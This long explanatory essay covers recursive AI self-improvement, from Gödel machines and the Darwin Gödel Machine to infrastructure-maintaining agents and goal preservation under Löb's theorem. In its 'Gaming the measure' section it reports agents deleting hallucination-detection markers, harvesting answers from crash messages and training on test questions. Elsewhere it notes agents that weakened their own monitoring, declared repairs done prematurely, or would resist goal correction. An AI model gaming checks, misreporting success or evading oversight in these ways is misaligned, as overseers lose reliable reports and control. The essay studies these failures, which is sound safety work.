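Useful proofs are also very hard to find. Schmidhuber's initial searcher runs through all possible proof-generating programs and gives the shorter ones more time. Suppose these programs are built from a set of 10 instructions, and the shortest one that finds a useful proof is 30 instructions long. The searcher may need about 10^30 times as many steps as that program takes to run. Schmidhuber calls this search optimal in order of complexity because this factor doesn't depend on how hard the problem is, but no computer could run that many steps.

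Language models that write proofs would make the search for proofs far more efficient, and some improvements are easy to prove, such as Schmidhuber's example of a change that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast. Proving that a change in behaviour will help is much harder. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for a coding agent, which may help or confuse the agent depending on the model and the task. A proof that the tool helps would need axioms that predict how a network with billions of weights will respond to bugs that nobody has reported. A superintelligence could formalise more of its world than people can, but some real improvements have no proof in a given formal system. Löb's theorem also makes it harder for a system to trust its successors' proofs.

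### Tests instead of proofs

Language models made it practical to try a rewrite and measure the result. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It takes a task's scoring function and a first solution, asks a language model for better solutions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code. Its own score is the average score of the solutions it produces on *n* tasks:

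*û*(*I*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*)),

where *I* is the improver, *u* is a task's scoring function and *s* is its first solution. In each round, the current improver uses *û* to produce the next one.

GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use strategies such as genetic algorithms, and the improver's average results got better over three rounds. Zelikman and colleagues then tested an improved version on five kinds of problem they had not used in the process. It beat the original on all five, by 1.5 to 54 percentage points. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, self-improvement made the results worse. Zelikman and colleagues do not call this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed.

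SICA (self-improving coding agent), a 2025 system, applied the idea to a whole agent. Its developers reported that it raised its score on a sample of SWE-bench tasks from 17% to 53% by editing its own code. It always continued from the best version so far, so it could get stuck if a further gain first required a change that lowered the score.

The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this by keeping an archive. It starts with one simple coding agent and repeats these steps:

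1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add it.
4. The new agent tries 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to another 140.
5. Every new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

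The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *α* is the agent's score and *n* is the number of its children that can edit code. Take an archive of three agents. One scores 50% and has four such children, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The others score 40% and 20% and have no children, so their weights are about 0.27 and 0.05. The agent that scores 40% is the most likely parent, with a probability of 65%, and even the weakest has an 11% chance.

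After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the first one. This was about as good as a leading open-source agent designed by people, which solved 51% of the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues also ran restricted versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (tasks in several programming languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
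| Always edits the best agent so far, as SICA does | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The restricted version, in which the starting agent makes every edit, is the best test of whether the process is recursive. It scored 11 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at making the next improvement. They also edited more reliably, since 51% of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32% in the restricted version. However, these SWE-bench figures appear to come from one run of each version, and the full run cost about $22,000, more than twice as much as the restricted one.

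The edits were ordinary software engineering. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single passage, and to try again if an attempt had changed only the tests. Some of the improvement carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, the evolved agent scored only about one point higher than the starting agent when it was moved to other models.

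### How luck looks like progress

A system that creates many variants and keeps the best will seem to improve even if none of its edits helps. Suppose 80 variants each have a 50% chance of solving any task, and each tries 60 tasks. The standard deviation of one variant's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065,

or 6.5 percentage points. On average, the highest of 80 such scores lies about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, which is 16 points. The winner will appear to solve 66% of the tasks, then fall back to about 50% on new ones.

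Longer tests shrink the illusion slowly. It is still about 9 points with 200 tasks for each variant, and reducing it to 1.6 points would take 6,000 tasks. The calculation treats every attempt as a separate coin toss. Real variants tend to succeed on the same tasks, which reduces the illusion, but a system can also keep edits that help only on the tasks it tests on.

Luck may explain part of the gain on Polyglot, though it can't explain the 30-point rise on SWE-bench. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to choose it and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark.

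The simplest remedy is to test the winning program on tasks drawn after the search is over. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* with programs that an AI wrote for a simulated robot. They also tested whether the AI was learning from its mistakes or just getting more attempts. Repairing its previous program worked better than starting afresh in all eight comparisons. But when the fresh start could also keep the best of several attempts, repair won by only five to three, which could easily be chance. Most of the advantage of repair seemed to come from inheriting the previous program, with feedback on how it had performed adding only a little.

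Rare failures are even harder to measure. Bai and colleagues point out that an exam of 100 runs with no unsafe movements shows only that the true rate is probably below 3.6%. A superintelligence might predict the effect of an edit well enough to test only a few candidates, which would make it less likely to choose one that scored well by chance. But it would need as many runs as anyone else to measure a small difference or a rare failure.

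### Gaming the measure

Adding tests doesn't help if the system finds a way to score well without doing the task. The model in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes made up tool results, for example by writing that all the tests had passed when it had not run any. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search for agents that prevented this. Their software added special markers to the record of every real tool call. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points.

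One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two edits in its line of descent. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but the scoring program could no longer detect them. The best agent that had not cheated scored 1.67. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see them.

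More recent agents have found subtler ways to cheat. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on the field, describes an agent in a 2026 benchmark, the Meta-Agent Challenge, that had to build a program to solve a set of tasks. It built one that crashed on purpose so that the error messages contained the correct answers, and then submitted those answers. In another benchmark, PostTrainBench, some agents trained a model on the test questions or handed in a model that someone else had already trained. According to the essay, stronger models cheat more often and more subtly.

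Lenat's remedy of putting the evaluator out of reach would have protected the markers. It would not have stopped the agent that read its own error messages, because that agent exploited information leaking from the evaluator without altering the evaluator itself. A superintelligence would be better than any present agent at finding such leaks, and better at closing them if it had that goal.

### Editing the editor

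The Darwin Gödel Machine can change how its agents work but not its rules for picking parents or keeping agents. Several successors change those rules. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the systems in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. It might therefore rate an agent that scores 45% and has descendants averaging 55% above one that scores 50% and has descendants averaging 42%.

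Other systems can rewrite the editing procedure itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, and attributes gains in several domains to this design. Gödel Agent does this by replacing parts of its own program as it runs. If a system like this found that its large edits usually failed, it could change its procedure to make smaller ones. The Red Queen Gödel Machine also changes the criteria it uses to judge its agents, which makes its scores harder to compare over time.

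Many systems still keep the outer procedure fixed for safety or simplicity. In Yu and colleagues' agent memory system, a fixed gate accepts a change only if it repairs the failures that prompted it and doesn't make the agent worse on a separate set of tasks. On simulated customer service for a shop, the system raised Claude Opus 5's success rate from 72.4% to 87.9%.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed task scores from the process altogether. In each round, their system, ELITE, does the following:

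1. A language model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements.
2. The agent implements each one in a separate copy of itself.
3. Automatic checks discard copies that do not compile or lack a required part.
4. The model compares the remaining copies and looks for changes that work together, overlap, conflict or are incomplete.
5. It writes a new agent that combines the compatible changes. If this agent passes a stricter set of automatic checks, it replaces the old one.

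Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with two systems that choose agents by their scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. All three used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the scores are averages of three runs.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 | $45 |
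| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 | $8 |

The two older systems gained almost nothing on the benchmarks they had not used for selection, which suggests they had adapted to the 60 tasks. But ELITE also improved most on SWE-bench Pro, by 26 points compared with 9 and 5 on the others, even though it never received a score on any of the three. Part of the difference between the columns must therefore come from the benchmarks themselves, perhaps because the starting agent was especially bad at something the Pro tasks require.

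Ren and colleagues changed ELITE so that it tested the seven copies and kept the one that scored highest. The result on SWE-bench Pro rose to 91.7%, while the other two scores fell to 70% and 62%. This was a single run, but selecting on a small set of tasks would be expected to have this effect.

ELITE still needs some outside checks. Without the automatic checks, its final agents averaged 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, no better than the starting agent. Even with them, in one run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, two of the five new agents the system accepted were worse than the agents they replaced. The method probably also benefits from its model's training on text about good coding tools. A system looking for improvements that nobody had described could rely less on its own assessment of the code.

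### From proof to self-assessment

Verifiers differ in how easily a useless change can get past them. The table runs from the strongest to the weakest.

| Verifier | What it can establish | How a useless change could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A precise statement holds in every case it covers | The statement leaves out something important |
| Running the program | The program works, or is faster, in the cases tried | It fails in other cases |
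| Benchmark score | The agent solves more of a sample of tasks | Luck, leaked answers or a fit to that sample |
| Another model's judgement | The change looks good to a separate reader | Persuasive wording or shared blind spots |
| Self-assessment | The change looks good to the system that made it | The same mistake affects both the work and the judgement |

The order is approximate, because a carefully protected benchmark can be more reliable than a handful of easy tests or a proof of a trivial statement.

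Strong verifiers also tend to check only narrow properties. The slow coding agent could prove that a new search function finds the same files as the old one, and it could time both to see which is faster. It would need a benchmark to learn whether the new function helps it fix more bugs, and it would have to use judgement to predict whether the new code will be easy to extend next year. A self-improving system therefore needs several verifiers, and ELITE's results suggest that even simple mechanical checks can make a weak verifier much more useful.

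### Does a fixed model impose a ceiling?

A perfect verifier would not guarantee that improvement continued. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give a simple argument that gains must eventually shrink to nothing if quality has a fixed maximum. Let *V* be a quality score that can't exceed 1, and let *η*(*t*) be the gain in round *t*. However many rounds there are, the gains can't add up to more than the room left at the start:

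*η*(1) + *η*(2) + *η*(3) + … ≤ 1 − *V*(start).

An agent that starts at 60% can gain at most 40 points, so at most four rounds can add 10 points or more, and at most 40 can add one point or more. The gains can continue forever only if they become ever smaller, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns.

Applying this to an agent with frozen weights requires two more assumptions. The first is that a better scaffold can let the agent make changes it couldn't make before. The second is that every set of weights has a ceiling that no scaffold can raise. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues state both assumptions explicitly but don't prove them.

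Together, the assumptions imply that an agent may seem to have stopped improving long before it reaches its ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 90%. The agent starts at 60%, gains 4, 2 and 1 points, and appears to be levelling off at around 68%. It then writes a tool that lets it test each part of a program separately, and gains another 12, 6 and 3 points. Someone who checked only the weights for changes would have no warning of these later gains. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors track changes to the scaffold as well.

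Choosing the best answer from many agents can't give a better result than the best agent could produce. A majority vote could, but only if the agents make different mistakes. In an experiment with 30 agents that all used Claude models, most of the agents failed on 23 of 55 programming tasks, so a vote would have failed on those too.

In the same experiment, agents had four attempts at each task. With a Claude Sonnet model, the average improvement was 15.6 points on the second attempt, 6.8 on the third and 2.9 on the fourth. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it was 9.7, 3.6 and 3.3. These figures fit the argument, but they can't show that a ceiling caused the decline. Agents stopped working on a task once they had solved it, so the average included more zeros with each attempt, and the remaining tasks were the hardest.

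Data from real software projects have a similar weakness. In 70% of the AI-assisted sessions with more than one saved change, the changes got smaller as the session went on. But 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools followed the same pattern. People also make large changes first and then polish the details, whether or not they are near the limit of their ability.

All these data come from agents that revise their work, not agents that rewrite their scaffolds. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed a better experiment but have not run it. It would keep the model fixed and compare agents with no tools, agents that can run tests, agents that can also search the code, and agents that can write new tools and keep them. Every agent would attempt the same tasks for the same number of rounds. If better scaffolds extend what an agent can do, they should let it solve tasks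 that it could not solve before in any number of attempts.

A superintelligence that could retrain itself would not be limited to what one set of weights can do. Its gains on any test with a maximum score would still shrink to zero, but they would be a poor measure of its abilities. A system that scores 99% on a benchmark can gain only one more point, however much better it becomes at designing its successor.

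## Running a computing environment that changes itself

An agent with excellent code can still fail because a disk fills up, a password expires or someone updates a library. It needs working servers, networks and databases, as well as its dependencies, which are the outside programs and libraries that its code uses. It also needs the right permissions, the rules about which program may read or change what. An AI that maintained all of this would be changing the environment it was running in, so one mistake could shut it down before it could correct the mistake.

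Changes to a computing environment often cause problems. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a large cloud service in which bugs in code and configuration caused 39.5% of severe incidents.

### Autonomic computing

In 2001, IBM warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to manage. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), describes the company's proposed solution. People would set the goals, and the system would configure, optimise, repair and protect itself. Paul Horn, IBM's senior vice president of research, had named this approach autonomic computing after the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate without conscious thought.

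In this design, every part of the system has a manager, a program that monitors the part, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes it. The four steps use shared knowledge, such as how the system normally behaves and which parts depend on which.

Suppose twelve servers run the slow coding agent's model. Each has 64 gigabytes of memory and normally uses 40. Two of them receive an update with a memory leak, which means that the program never frees some of the memory it has finished with. Their memory use grows by 2 gigabytes an hour, so they will crash after 12 hours. The loop might go like this:

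1. **Monitor.** The manager records every server's memory use. After three hours, two servers are using 46 gigabytes.
2. **Analyse.** All twelve servers have the same traffic, but only these two run the new version, and the rise began when they received it. The update is the likely cause.
3. **Plan.** Restarting the servers would free the memory, but the leak would fill it again. Going back to the old version should stop the leak, at the price of losing the update's benefits for now.
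4. **Execute.** The manager moves requests away from one server, restores the old version and watches the memory for an hour before it does the same to the other.

The manager then adds the case to its knowledge, perhaps with a new test that runs each update for several hours under simulated traffic. Recent agents do something similar. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes an agent that turns past repairs into reusable instructions. The agent resolved recurring faults up to 2.1 times as fast as one without stored instructions.

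Kephart and Chess warned that self-management would reduce human errors but greatly magnify the effect of any error in the goals. A manager whose only goal is to keep memory use below 45 gigabytes could achieve it by turning users away.

### How corrections can make a system oscillate

Late feedback can turn a sensible correction into a new problem. Suppose a jump in traffic leaves a service ten servers short. A controller checks every five minutes and corrects the whole error, but its readings are five minutes old.

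| Minute | Actual state | Reading | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 short | Correct number | None |
| 5 | 10 short | 10 short | Add 10 |
| 10 | Correct number | 10 short | Add 10 |
| 15 | 10 too many | Correct number | None |
| 20 | 10 too many | 10 too many | Remove 10 |
| 25 | Correct number | 10 too many | Remove 10 |
| 30 | 10 short | Correct number | None |

The cycle then repeats forever, although traffic has not changed since the start. If *x*(*t*) is the shortage at step *t* and the controller corrects a fraction *k* of the error it reads, then

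*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* × *x*(*t* − 1).

The swings stay the same size when *k* = 1, grow when *k* is larger and die away when it is smaller. When readings are *d* steps old, the swings die away only if *k* is less than 2 sin(*π*/(4*d* + 2)). This limit is 1 for a delay of one step, 0.62 for two and 0.28 for five, so a controller with slower feedback has to make smaller corrections.

A more intelligent controller would remember that it had just added ten servers and wouldn't add them again. This would stop the oscillation as long as the controller correctly predicted the effects of its own actions. It still couldn't respond to an unexpected change until it detected some sign of that change.

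Two controllers can cause the same trouble even without a delay. If both see a shortage of ten servers and both add ten, the service has ten too many. Both then remove ten, and the shortage returns. Either controller alone would have fixed it in one step. Kephart and Chess point out that when many managers adapt to one another, nothing guarantees that they will settle, even if outside conditions are stable. Copies of one AI could agree on which of them handles a problem, but agreeing with other companies' systems would be harder.

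Some failures sustain themselves after the original cause has gone. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) built an example in *SREGym* using a hotel booking service that received 3,000 requests a second. Its programs gave up on a request after 50 milliseconds and tried again up to 30 times. A brief overload of the processors made requests time out, and the repeated attempts, potentially 90,000 more a second, kept the service overloaded. Someone has to reduce the repeated attempts, because waiting for the processors to recover would not end the failure.

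### How to survive constant change

Engineers already have several ways to change a system without breaking it for long. One is version control, which stores every past version of the code and configuration and makes a faulty change easy to find. If one of the last 1,000 changes caused a fault, an engineer can find that change in at most ten tests by testing the version in the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the fault, and repeating.

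In a staged release, a few machines receive a change first, and the rest receive it only if the first ones keep working properly. If the first stage handles 100,000 requests, a fault that breaks one request in 10,000 will break about ten of them, which should stop the release. A fault that breaks one in a million has about a 90% chance of breaking none, so it will probably reach every machine. The length of the stage also matters, because a one-hour trial could end long before a slow memory leak crashes a server.

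Automatic rollback restores the old version as soon as measurements cross a set limit. In Kephart and Chess's example, an accounting system installs five new modules, finds errors in the output of three, and returns to the old version within minutes. It identifies the module that caused the errors only after the rollback. Diagnosing the fault first would have left users with wrong accounts for longer.

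Rollback can fail if the new version has already changed the data. If it has stored a week of customer records in a new format, the old program may not be able to read them. Engineers can avoid this by first releasing a version that reads both formats, and switching to the new format only when every machine runs that version.

Stable interfaces limit how far a change can spread. An interface is the agreed form of the requests and replies that pass between two programs. If a database keeps answering queries in the agreed form, its developers can replace all of its internals without changing the programs that use it.

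Backups protect the data, but a faulty clean-up program that can delete the live data may also be able to delete the backups. They are safer in a store where the changing system can add new copies but can't alter old ones. Monitoring needs similar protection. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring around them. Lenat applied the same principle to EURISKO by giving it a small part that the program could not modify. A superintelligence might find a flaw in the software that enforces such a barrier, so a backup on a disconnected disk would be safer still.

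### Small risks add up

Suppose each change has a 0.1% chance of doing harm that all these checks miss. The chance that *n* changes do such harm at least once is

1 − 0.999^*n*.

If each change independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 63% over 1,000 changes and 99.3% over 5,000. A team that makes ten changes a day reaches 1,000 in a little over three months. A group of agents might make that many in a day. To keep the risk below 1% over a million changes, the chance of harm per change would have to be about one in 100 million.

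This calculation treats the changes as independent. If one AI makes all of them and misunderstands something about the system, the same fault may appear in hundreds of places.

Later checks can keep hidden faults from piling up forever. Suppose a system makes 1,000 changes a week, which add one hidden fault on average, and a weekly audit finds and fixes a tenth of all hidden faults. The number of hidden faults will level off at about ten, because the audit then removes one a week. If the system made changes ten times as fast, with the same error rate and the same audit, the number would level off at about 100. An AI that speeds up its own maintenance therefore has to make changes more carefully or audit them better to keep the number of hidden faults the same.

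### Lehman's laws with a machine maintainer

Programs need maintenance even if they contain no faults. In the early 1970s, Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady began to formulate laws of software evolution from a study of IBM's operating system OS/360 (Neamtiu, 2011). The table *Lehman's Laws of Software Evolution* summarises the eight resulting laws. Its last column gives a judgement about how each would fare if an AI did the maintenance.

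| Law | Content | With an AI maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing change | A program in real use needs constant adaptation, or it becomes less satisfactory | Holds |
| Increasing complexity | Complexity grows unless someone works to reduce it | Holds, but the work gets cheaper |
| Self-regulation | The process regulates its own rate of growth | Unclear |
| Constant work rate | Average activity stays the same over the program's life | Probably fails |
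| Conservation of familiarity | Each release changes about as much as earlier ones | Probably weakens |
| Continuing growth | Functions have to keep increasing to satisfy users | Holds while users want more |
| Declining quality | Quality falls without rigorous maintenance | Holds |
| Feedback system | Many feedback loops drive the process | Holds |

The law of continuing change is the most likely to keep holding, because it depends on the world outside the program. Tax rules, hardware and attackers would keep changing however intelligent the maintainer was. The constant work rate seems to depend more on how human organisations work, and it already seems to be ending. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity.

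The evidence for the laws is also weak. Jones, who writes the blog The Shape of Code, points out that the OS/360 data was the only public dataset of its kind at the time, and argues that it would attract little attention today.

*Laws of Software Evolution* quotes Lehman's 1980 wording of the first law, which adds that change continues until replacing the program becomes cheaper than changing it further. An AI that could write a new program in a day would reach that point much sooner. It might then lose the many small corrections people had made to the old program without recording why.

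### How well agents repair running systems

Agents do best on familiar faults. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that run part of a cloud network with millions of customers. They resolved more than 90% of well-understood failures without human help, in minutes instead of hours. They made unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of these visibly affected customers. The system handles only supported categories of incident, so these figures don't measure how well it would cope with a new kind of failure.

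Clark and colleagues tested agents on a wider range of faults, using 90 in live systems. The agents correctly diagnosed 38.1% to 72.6% of the faults and repaired 40.4% to 78.5%, depending on the agent and model. They were good at fixing faults in applications but much worse at fixing faults elsewhere, such as in the operating system or the hardware.

Late feedback causes many of the failures. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,000 trials on 20 tasks. The best configuration, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3%. Agents usually made their first correct change within minutes. In 1,638 trials they made every change in the reference solution, but 672 of these trials failed. In 340 of those failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for example while a queue was still emptying or damaged records remained. In most of the others, the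 agent broke a safety rule, often by changing something it had already fixed.

More reasoning did little to prevent such mistakes. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised the success rate from 39.2% to 43.8% and more than doubled the cost. A superintelligence should at least know that a queue needs time to empty, but it would still have to wait for the queue to empty before confirming the repair.

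Agents do far worse when faults overlap. Tian and colleagues introduced about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at any time, and removed each one after four to twelve minutes. The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and finding causes. A fixed set of rules without a language model repaired the most faults while they were active, and it repaired only 2.4% of them. In one run, Claude Code found the faulty service but tried two useless configuration changes and a forbidden patch before it rolled back the update. By then the fault was due to end in two minutes, which was too late for the repair to count.

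This test was deliberately harsher than normal operation and used cheap models. When Tian and colleagues gave one agent only five faults per run, it handled 16.7% of them from start to finish, compared with none in the full test. People can still do much better. Fu and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of problems, while the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

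### When reports outrun repairs

Security flaws need repair before they cause an incident. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a two-year contest for systems that find and patch flaws with no human help. In the 2025 final, seven systems searched 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C.

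A patch may also fix less than it seems to. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious flaws. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place.

Finding software flaws has become much easier than getting them fixed. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used Claude models to look for flaws in important software, and Anthropic keeps a public count of those it reports to open-source projects. Openwall (2026) quotes the May figures, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

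| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the backlog tripled. Even more candidate flaws were awaiting review. By November, Claude had produced 37,966 candidates, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them, judging 94.2% of those to be real. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human checking as the bottleneck.

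Critics count far fewer fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217, because it includes only entries marked as fixed in the public ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company withholds a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends, which probably accounts for much of the gap. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compares VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's figures and finds the criticism only partly justified.

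The complaint about the burden on maintainers has better support. Anthropic sent them 3,225 of its reports without an outside check. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports and examined 34. Nineteen were not security flaws, and six were real but minor. Claude also tends to exaggerate how serious flaws are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%.

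Companies that control their own code can fix it faster. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. An AI repairing software it controlled would be more like Oracle than like an outsider sending bug reports to curl.

### Which delays would remain

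More intelligence would shorten the delays that come from thinking. A superintelligence could discard false reports before anyone had to read them, trace faults faster and write more complete patches. It could also prove that a patch left the rest of a program's behaviour unchanged, so maintainers would have less to check. It would save less time when copying a large database or waiting for a rare fault to reappear.

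The AI would still have to wait for other people to make decisions. A maintainer has to accept a patch, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once a fix is available, but notes that this doesn't guarantee wide installation. Customers may refuse to let a service shut down for maintenance, and suppliers need time to deliver new machines. Anthropic also names chip production and power grid expansion as possible limits on AI progress.

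An AI could avoid some of this waiting by keeping its own copy of each library and patching it the same day. But each copy would gradually diverge from the original, and the AI would have to adapt every later improvement to fit it or go without. With thousands of dependencies, the AI would always have maintenance to do.

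## Keeping goals and safety through successive versions

An AI could go wrong if an update changed its goals. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all AI systems will try to protect their goals from such changes. An agent judges every plan by its present goals, including a plan to build a successor. A successor with different goals would probably do less to achieve the present ones, so the agent has a reason to reject it.

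Suppose the coding agent wants bugs to be properly fixed and can choose between two successors. One shares this goal and would fix 120 bugs a day. The other wants to close as many bug reports as possible, and would close 300 a day but fix only 40 bugs. The agent would judge them by how many bugs they properly fix, so it should choose the successor that shares its goal.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives three exceptions to the argument, all of which he considers odd cases. An agent may have a goal that refers to its own stored goals, such as wanting them to be erased. It may delete part of a very long list of goals to save memory. Or it may add a desire for costly revenge and show this to its rivals to deter them from attacking.

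The argument also assumes that the agent has goals definite enough to rank possible futures, enough foresight to see that a rewrite will affect its later choices, and some way to check a successor's goals. Omohundro expects capable systems to write out their goals explicitly before they modify themselves, even if their designers left those goals implicit in an algorithm.

An agent that preserves its goals also preserves any mistakes in them. Omohundro describes a chess robot whose designers told it to maximise the number in a register that counts its wins. The robot could increase the number without playing, and it would have no reason to let anyone correct the goal. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) therefore calls for agents that accept correction because they treat themselves as possibly flawed. It reports that nobody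 had yet defined this property formally.

### Why an agent can't prove that its successor is safe

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Like the Gödel machine, the agent in the simplest design acts only when it has proved that the action meets its standard.

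Suppose that Parent is such an agent and wants to build Child, which is faster but follows the same rule. Both use the same formal system, *T*, and act only if *T* proves that the action is safe. Parent might reason like this:

1. Child will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. If *T* proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, everything Child does will be safe.

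Parent can establish the first step by reading Child's code. Parent has to prove the second step in *T*, but Löb's theorem prevents this, even though the step seems obvious.

The logician Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955. It applies to any formal system that can handle ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. Let □*S* mean "*T* proves *S*". The theorem is:

If *T* proves □*S* → *S*, then *T* proves *S*.

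In other words, a system can prove that any proof it finds of a statement would be correct only if it can already prove the statement. If *T* could prove Parent's second step for every action, it could also prove that every action is safe, including harmful ones, which a sound system can't do. Parent could still prove the step for a particular action, but only if *T* can prove that this action is safe. Parent would therefore have to check all Child's possible actions beforehand, which would defeat the purpose of building something smarter.

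The proof of Löb's theorem uses Gödel's methods to construct a self-referential sentence *L* that is equivalent to □*L* → *S*, or "if *T* proves this sentence, then *S*". Now suppose that *T* proves □*S* → *S*.

1. If *T* proves *L*, it also proves the equivalent sentence □*L* → *S*.
2. If *T* proves *L*, it can check that proof, so it proves □*L* as well. Together with □*L* → *S*, this gives a proof of *S*. *T* can follow this reasoning, so it proves □*L* → □*S*.
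3. Combining this with □*S* → *S*, *T* proves □*L* → *S*.
4. But □*L* → *S* is equivalent to *L*, so *T* has proved *L*.
5. Since *T* has proved *L*, it can also prove □*L*.
6. From □*L* and □*L* → *S*, *T* proves *S*.

If *S* is the false statement 0 = 1, then □*S* → *S* means that *T* never proves 0 = 1, or in other words that *T* is consistent. Löb's theorem then gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that if *T* proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1.

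Limiting the length of the proofs does not automatically remove the problem. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents that search only for proofs up to a certain length.

### Ways round the obstacle

Parent could approve Child by using a stronger system, with an extra axiom stating that everything Child's system proves is true. But Child's own successor would then need a still weaker system. An AI that started with a stack of 100 such axioms could start a chain of 100 successors, but the last could not approve another. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but concluded that these only partly solve the underlying puzzle.

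Another option is to limit what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean letting it improve the code it reasons with, but not the code that decides what it does.

A system could also require proofs of narrower properties. Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that every change a program makes to itself should come with a proof. If a fixed outside checker verifies these proofs, the program doesn't have to prove that its own reasoning is sound. This would suit a property such as "never writes to the backup disk" better than a goal that nobody can state precisely.

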